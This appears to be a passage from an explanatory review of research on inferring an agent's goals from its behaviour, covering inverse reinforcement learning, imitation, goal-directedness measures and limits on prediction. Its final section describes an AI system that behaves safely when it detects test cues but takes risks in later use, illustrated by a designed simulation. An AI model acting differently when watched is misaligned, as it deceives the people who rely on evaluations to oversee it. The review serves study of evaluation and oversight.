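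Qiao and Beling simulated 400 agents moving around a 10×10 grid, half with noisy versions of one reward function and half with noisy versions of another. The observer saw only six steps of each trip. They grouped the agents using either inferred rewards or simple statistics about the trips, and scored the groups from 0 (unrelated to the true groups) to 1 (a perfect match). With 16 trips per agent, rewards from one IRL method scored 0.78, while two sets of statistics scored 0.02 or less. With 200 trips, the rewards scored 0.81 and the statistics at most 0.16. However, the benefit depended on the IRL method. Abbeel and Ng's IRL algorithm did no better than the statistics, because six steps per trip gave it a poor estimate of the agents' long-term results.

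Their second test used agents that weren't maximising the modelled reward at all. Each agent interviewed applicants in random order and had to accept or reject each one on the spot, with the aim of hiring the best. The agents followed simple rules that psychologists had found in people. The model that Qiao and Beling used for IRL records only the current applicant's position in the queue, so it cannot represent two of the three rules. They then tried to sort agents that followed the same rule into groups with different settings:

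| Rule for hiring an applicant who is the best so far | Records per agent | Score from simple statistics | Score from inferred rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait until a fixed position in the queue | 1 | 0.06 | 0.55 |
| | 91 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Wait for a run of weaker applicants first | 1 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| | 91 | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| Wait until a certain number have been the best so far | 1 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
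| | 91 | 0.69 | 0.65 |

The rewards were most useful when data were scarce, and they usually helped even when the model was wrong. They cannot have been what the agents actually wanted, but they summarised each agent's behaviour in a way that made differences between agents easier to detect. Qiao and Beling did not compare them with cloned policies, which might have summarised the behaviour equally well.

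### Learning a task from one to three demonstrations

Inferring a goal is most worthwhile when demonstrations are very few and the next situation will look different. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* describes RIR, a robot system designed for this case. After one to three demonstrations, RIR infers a short computer program that turns any scene into a set of goals, an order in which to achieve them and constraints to respect. For example, the program might specify that all the utensils go in a pot, upright and in order of size. The robot can then run the same program in a kitchen with different utensils.

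RIR works in four steps:

1. It reconstructs the demonstration as a three-dimensional scene containing separate objects.
2. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, proposes programs that might express what the demonstrator intended.
3. A planner scores each program by how rational the demonstration would have been if that was the intention.
4. The vision-language model revises the programs in light of the scores, and the process repeats.

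The score uses the Boltzmann rule twice, once for the choice of plan and once for the movements that carry it out. It also compares the observed plan with alternatives, so a detour is evidence for an extra goal only if a more direct plan was available. Similarly, someone who only wanted a mug on a coaster might tilt it on the way. If the demonstrator keeps the mug upright throughout, that is evidence for a program that requires it to stay upright.

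In simulation, RIR faced 35 tasks of rearranging objects on a table. For comparison, the same kind of vision-language model proposed and revised programs without the planner's scores. The table shows how often the inferred program produced the right result in a new scene:

| Tasks | Demonstrations | RIR | Without the planner's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 1 | 30% | 19% |
| Spatial | 3 | 59% | 22% |
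| Spatial, with conditions or counting | 3 | 24% | 14% |

Extra demonstrations helped much more when the system scored how well each program explained them. On a real robot arm, RIR inferred the correct program for three of four long tasks from a single demonstration. Its plans were right in 42% of new scenes after one demonstration and 57% after three. Without the planner's scores, only 10% were right after three. These percentages don't count execution errors, and the robot sometimes missed or dropped objects when carrying out the plans.

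These experiments show the value of modelling rationality, but they do not compare RIR with a clone. The robot also started with a lot of knowledge, including a perception system, a planner that could already pick up and place objects, and information about what people usually want from a vision-language model. A clone needs none of this and can learn movements, such as pouring or folding, that RIR's planner did not cover.

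### Can a learner outperform its demonstrator?

A clone that reproduces the demonstrator's policy exactly performs exactly as well as the demonstrator. But in *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a model only to imitate recorded chess games, and it sometimes played better than every player in the data. This is some evidence against the stronger claim in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) that there is "no reason to believe" pure imitation would generalise beyond the ability of the people it copies.

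They prove that low-temperature sampling can make this possible. The clone raises each action's probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. At T = 1, the clone on the original grid goes east from the start 90% of the time. This rises to 98.8% at T = 0.5 and approaches 100% as T approaches zero.

Suppose ten chess players face the same ten positions, and each player finds the best move in nine but blunders in a different one. In every position, nine of the ten players choose the best move. A clone that samples moves as often as the players chose them (T = 1) is right 90% of the time, like the players, but one that always takes the most common move is right every time. If all ten players blundered in the same position, either clone would repeat their mistake.

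*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) calls this "skill denoising" and describes two other ways in which an imitator can outperform its sources. It can collect knowledge from specialists if each mostly produces data in their own field. It can also combine pieces of knowledge that no single source had put together, if the data are varied enough and include examples of such combinations. The paper leaves out the discovery of entirely new skills.

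*Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev, Shih and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that learns a single policy from all demonstrators while estimating how skilled each one is in each state, whereas picking the most common action treats them all alike. The learned policy can outperform the best demonstrator, and the method needs no model of the reward. It beat competing methods in 21 of 23 settings, including robot control and chess, with an average improvement of 7%.

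All these methods work only if good actions stand out somewhere in the data. IRL can also correct a mistake that every demonstrator makes every time. Suppose the grid has no wall, but an agent always reaches A by going north, east, east and south. A clone takes four steps at any temperature. An observer who knows that each step has a reward of −1 and infers that the agent wants to reach A can plan the two-step route.

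The shorter route is an improvement only if the detour was a mistake. The agent may like the middle row, as the walker liked the park, and the shorter route would then be worse by the agent's own standards. An observer who fixes the reward for every step at −1 rules out such a preference. If the observer instead lets IRL estimate those rewards, it may infer the preference and keep the detour.

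## Can behaviour show that a system has goals, or what it will do in new situations?

Cloning describes an agent by its responses, while IRL and goal recognition describe it by its goals. Either way, the observer chooses the kind of description before looking at the data. The observer could instead try both and see which predicts the behaviour better.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett described different "stances" an observer can take to predict a system. An observer who takes the physical stance uses the laws of physics and what the system is made of. An observer who takes the intentional stance treats the system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and works out what such an agent would do. In Dennett's view, it makes sense to say that a system has goals if assuming them helps to predict it.

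*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of Dennett's examples. Saying that a falling stone "wants" to reach the ground does not explain why its path is a parabola, so physics gives a better explanation. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the rule "start heating when it is too cold" and the goal "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. For a neural network that plays Go well, "it wants to win" is a far shorter description than a list of its weights.

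### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues turn this comparison into a calculation. They call a system a device when they describe it by rules from inputs to outputs, and an agent when they describe it by a goal it pursues. They average the predictions of many device models, weighted by their priors, to get the likelihood M_d, and do the same with agent models to get M_g. If both kinds are equally probable at the start, Bayes' rule gives

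P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

Orseau and colleagues modelled a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons, both as a device and as an agent. In a device model, the probabilities of the next move depend only on the last move and on what is directly ahead. In an agent model, the triangle is heading for one of the balloons and makes a suboptimal move with probability ε (the ε-greedy rule). They averaged over all possible device probabilities and over ε, so they did not have to choose values to fit each path.

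The table shows the negative log-likelihood of each path, where a lower number means a better prediction:

| Behaviour | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Takes 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Turns whenever it faces a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |
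| Heads for one balloon, then another (agent has a fixed goal) | 64.5 | 92.1 |
| The same path (agent may switch goals) | 64.5 | 30.3 |

The difference of 6.85 in the second row makes the odds about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. In the first row, assuming a goal scored worse than guessing every move at random, which would have scored 34.7. Random movement fits neither description, but the method can only choose between agent and device, and it gives random movement a 92% probability of being a device.

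The last two rows describe the same path. The device description won easily when the agent description assumed a fixed goal. Orseau and colleagues then allowed the goal to change with a probability of 1/(t + 1) at step t, and the agent description won by an even larger margin. Whether the triangle counted as an agent therefore depended on which kinds of agent the observer had considered.

### How the goal list and the priors affect the answer

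The same calculation works on the 3×3 grid. Suppose the observer has seen only the nine trips to A, and ignore the decision to stop. A device is a table of action probabilities for each cell, like a clone, with all probabilities equally likely beforehand. For a device, the steps from (0,0) have likelihood 1/10 and those from (1,0) have likelihood 1/55, so the nine trips have likelihood 1/550. For an agent heading for A, with every ε equally likely, the likelihood is 1/19. If A and B are the only candidate goals, the likelihood for an agent is about 1/38, and the probability that the system is an agent is 94%.

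But if the observer had started with 29 equally probable goals, and only A made these trips likely, the two descriptions would be about equally well supported. A long list of goals makes each one less probable in advance, while a short list may leave out the right one. For example, the triangle that turned at walls might have had the goal of avoiding them, but the list included only goals of reaching balloons.

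Orseau and colleagues also consider a prior that weights every computable description by 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is its length in bits. A device program can then include a planner, so describing an agent as a device adds at most the length of that planner. This limits how strong the evidence for an agent can become, however long the observer watches. Penalising running time as well weakens the limit but can create the opposite problem. The penalty does not apply to the planning in agent models, so everything may start to look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest doubling the penalty on the length of a goal to compensate, but behaviour cannot show whether that is the right correction.

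If the observer allows every possible goal and belief, behaviour alone cannot show that a system is not an agent. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, prove that any deterministic behaviour is the only optimal behaviour for some combination of goal and beliefs. For instance, the system may believe that it will lose all chance of success if it ever acts differently from how it actually does. This is much like the absurd rewards that Armstrong and Mindermann used, except that here the beliefs are absurd.

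McGregor and colleagues present their result as a challenge to tests like that of Orseau and colleagues. A Bayesian test can still favour one description if its priors penalise such contrived beliefs, which have to list every action just as a device description does. McGregor and colleagues suspect these beliefs will rarely help explain a real agent, but their theory does not yet provide a way to rank the explanations.

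### Measuring how goal-directed a system is

Later work has replaced the choice between agent and device with a matter of degree. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how much better an observer can predict a system by assuming that it pursues a given utility function than by guessing at random. They use the soft version of the Boltzmann rule from maximum causal entropy and choose the β that predicts best:

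score = max over β of E[Σ (log P_β(a | s) − log(1/k))], with the sum over decisions.

Here k is the number of actions available. In their example, a mouse sees cheese to its left or right and moves one way. If it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, its score is 0.19. If it always does, the score is 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. The agent on the 3×3 grid scores 0.37 if its only decision is whether to go to A or B.

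Because β can take any value, doubling all the utilities or reversing their sign leaves the score unchanged. A mouse that always avoids the cheese therefore gets the same score for goal-directedness towards it as one that always finds it. The measure shows that the cheese matters to the mouse's behaviour, but not whether the mouse wants it.

The score also depends on how the observer defines the goal. MacDermott and colleagues tested optimal policies on a small grid with a cliff and enlarged the goal from one square to four. The score for the true goal fell, because doing well on an easier task is weaker evidence of pursuing a goal. When they searched for the utility function that best predicted the policy's behaviour, the score stayed high, because the policy always went to the nearest goal squares and so behaved as if only those squares were the goal.

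*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) proposes a measure that doesn't require naming a goal. It is the ratio between the probability of getting a policy by choosing a reward function at random and solving for a near-optimal policy, and the probability of getting the same policy by choosing one at random. To estimate this ratio, Xu and Rivera trained a classifier on policies for 10,000 small random MDPs. The most informative feature was whether a policy stayed in the same state. Policies that the classifier rated as goal-directed did this less often.

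They also trained classifiers on the internal activity of language models. The classifiers could distinguish models fine-tuned with feedback on one token per example from models fine-tuned with feedback on every token, even on a new dataset. This shows that the two kinds of training leave different traces, but treating one of the traces as a sign of goals requires a further assumption.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no such measure of goal-directedness can be objective, because each one reflects how well a chosen formal model fits the system. A mouse that goes to the cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Goals are even harder to infer when two mice compete for the cheese. If one moves away, the other has to work out whether its rival is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and such calculations quickly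 become intractable. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that an observer can measure agency in general only relative to a frame of reference.

MacDermott and colleagues accept much of this. Any deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions by their measure, so they see little point in scoring a language model on its text output. They present the score as the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides, and warn that a low score may only mean that the observer did not measure the variables relevant to the system's goals. The score is still useful for comparing systems on the same variables and goals, but it cannot show whether a system has goals in general.

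A low score can also reflect lack of ability. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a method by Everitt and colleagues that first tests what a system can do, then compares its behaviour with the best it could achieve with those abilities. This distinguishes a system that cannot reach a goal from one that does not try, but the evaluator must still choose the goal.

### When the agent's beliefs are unknown

To predict an agent's behaviour, an observer needs to know its beliefs as well as its goals. The earlier prediction for the 3×3 grid with a wall at (1,0) was that 55% of trips would go to A, given β = 1 and a choice between destinations. This assumed that the agent knew it could walk through (1,1), a cell it never entered. If the agent believes that cell is blocked, it also believes that the shortest route to A goes past B and takes six steps, and the prediction falls to 14%. Both beliefs fit the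 original ten trips equally well.

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out how much an observer can still predict. They make assumptions that favour the observer:

- The agent acts as if it had a causal model of its surroundings, and it takes the decision with the highest expected utility according to that model.
- The observer sees the circumstances of each decision and the resulting utility, so there is no reward to infer.
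- The agent is "grounded", meaning that its beliefs about the effects of every decision are correct in the environment where the observer watches it.
- The observer has enough data to know those effects too.

Their main example is an AI system that chooses between two treatments, which we can call C and D, to help as many patients as possible recover. Recovery also depends on blood pressure. The observer wants to know which treatment the system will choose if every patient also takes a drug that gives them healthy blood pressure. Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that predict exactly the same results for the original patients but disagree about the new ones:

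| Patients | Recover with C | Recover with D | System's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original patients, either model | 40% | 60% | D |
| With the extra drug, one model | 20% | 80% | D |
| With the extra drug, the other model | 80% | 40% | C |

The observer can still put limits on what the system believes. Of the original patients, 40% already had healthy blood pressure, so the drug changes nothing for them. All of these patients recover with D and half recover with C. The observer cannot tell from the data how the other 60% would respond once the drug had changed their blood pressure. Between 40% and 100% of all patients must therefore recover with D, and between 20% and 80% with C. D's advantage could be anything from −40 to +80 percentage points, so the observer cannot rule out either choice.

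For outcomes that are either good or bad, and with no other information about the patient, the general rule is that the observer can rule out a decision d* if some other decision d satisfies

P(good outcome, z | d) > P(good outcome, z | d*) + 1 − P(z | d*),

where z is the value that the change imposes, such as healthy blood pressure. If no pair of decisions satisfies this, there are always two models that fit the data and lead to opposite choices. More observations of the same kind will not help. But if more than two thirds of the original patients had had healthy blood pressure, with the same recovery rates, the observer could have predicted that the system would choose D.

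The limits are tighter if the observer has also watched the system in related environments. But if the system knows that something about blood pressure has changed and nobody knows how, no amount of data from the original environment rules out any decision.

Some of a system's beliefs cannot be inferred from its behaviour, even when the situation stays the same. Under one definition, a decision is fair if the outcome would have been the same had the person belonged to another group. Bellot and colleagues prove that any behaviour is compatible with the system believing its decisions are fair in this sense. An observer therefore cannot conclude from behaviour alone that the system intends to be unfair.

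Weaker assumptions make the limits wider. If the system's beliefs about the original patients can be slightly wrong (by up to 0.1 in total variation, a measure of how much two distributions differ), the range for D's advantage widens to between −55 and +88 points. The system may also have learned to pursue its own idea of recovery. If that idea agrees with the real outcome for at least 90% of the patients who recover, the range is −64 to +82. If the observer doesn't know how the system's idea relates to the real outcome, the data don't narrow the range at all, and it stays at −100 to +100.

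### Agents that behave differently when watched

Most of the methods covered so far also assume that watching an agent does not change what it does, as in keyhole recognition. Suppose there was a camera at the start of all ten trips on the grid, but the agent always goes to B when there is no camera. A clone, an inferred reward and a goal recogniser would all miss this. Adding the camera to the description of the state would not help, because the record contains no trips without one.

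Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, applies this to tests of AI systems. The argument has three premises:

1. A test covers only a finite set of situations.
2. The system's behaviour can depend on a cue that is more common in tests than elsewhere.
3. At least two possible objectives lead to the same behaviour in every tested situation but to different behaviour in others.

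Therefore, no such test can distinguish these two objectives. The probability of a test record depends on the inputs the tester provides, the cue, and the system's action probabilities, all of which are the same under both objectives. The likelihoods are therefore equal, so by Bayes' rule the observer's relative belief in the two objectives does not change.

The proof relies mainly on the third premise and would hold without the second, because a finite test always leaves some situations untested. The second premise matters because it undermines the usual reason for trusting a test, which is that tested situations resemble later ones. If the system can detect the test, it may behave differently outside it, even in an otherwise identical situation.

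An observer might reply that a system with one consistent objective is simpler, and so more probable. Santos-Grueiro answers that ordinary fine-tuning can produce a language model that responds to a test cue. But that model was trained to respond to the cue, so it shows that such behaviour is possible but gives little evidence of how often it arises unintentionally.

A simulation illustrates the argument. An agent has to cross a 10×10 grid without falling into lava. In the tests, the bridge always has guardrails, but in later use it has them only half the time. One simulated agent always avoids the lava, while the other takes a risky short cut when it sees few guardrails. Each ran 100,000 times in each setting:

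| Agent | Failures in tests | Failures in later use |
|---|---|---|
| Always careful | 0.009% | 0.024% |
| Careful when there are guardrails | 0.008% | 48.381% |

Santos-Grueiro designed the second agent to behave this way, so the figures show how large the gap can be, not how common it is.

Making tests harder to recognise limits the gap. Let Z be everything the agent can observe and R the setting, which is equally likely to be a test or later use. Santos-Grueiro shows that the total variation V between the agent's actions in the two settings satisfies

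V ≤ √(2 I(Z; R)).

The mutual information I(Z; R) measures how much Z reveals about R. If a single yes-or-no cue lets the agent guess the setting correctly 60% of the time, the probability of any action can differ between the two settings by at most about 20 percentage points. If nothing the agent observes distinguishes the settings, it must behave the same way in both.

The observer can also look for evidence inside the system. Two objectives that lead to the same actions may involve different internal calculations, in which case a record of those calculations could tell the objectives apart. Santos-Grueiro does not claim that current methods can guarantee this. The observer also has to know what the internal activity stands for, as with Alice's reasoning in the poker example.

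*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tries this on a simpler problem, where the system had no reason to hide anything. GPT-OSS-20B was given a text map of a grid and asked to reach a goal one move at a time. The model made more mistakes on larger grids and on grids with more walls. An observer who sees only the moves cannot tell whether a mistake means the model was not really pursuing the goal or had misread the map.

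To find out, they trained a classifier to reconstruct the map from the model's internal activity just before it began to reason. The classifier identified about 70% of the cells correctly, and its estimates of the model's position and the goal were usually close. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real map were optimal on the reconstructed one. Many of the apparent failures to pursue the goal may therefore have been reasonable moves based on a mistaken map. Some of these moves could be optimal on the reconstructed map by chance, since more than one move is often optimal.

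Other mistakes suggest a competing goal. When Arghal and colleagues added a useless key, the model picked it up on 17% of trips, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. They suggest the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

It is also unclear whether the model acts on the reconstructed map. When Arghal and colleagues altered the internal activity one layer at a time, at the positions they had used to reconstruct the map, the model's moves did not change. The moves changed only when the researchers altered every layer at once, at the positions of the map itself or just before the model's answer.
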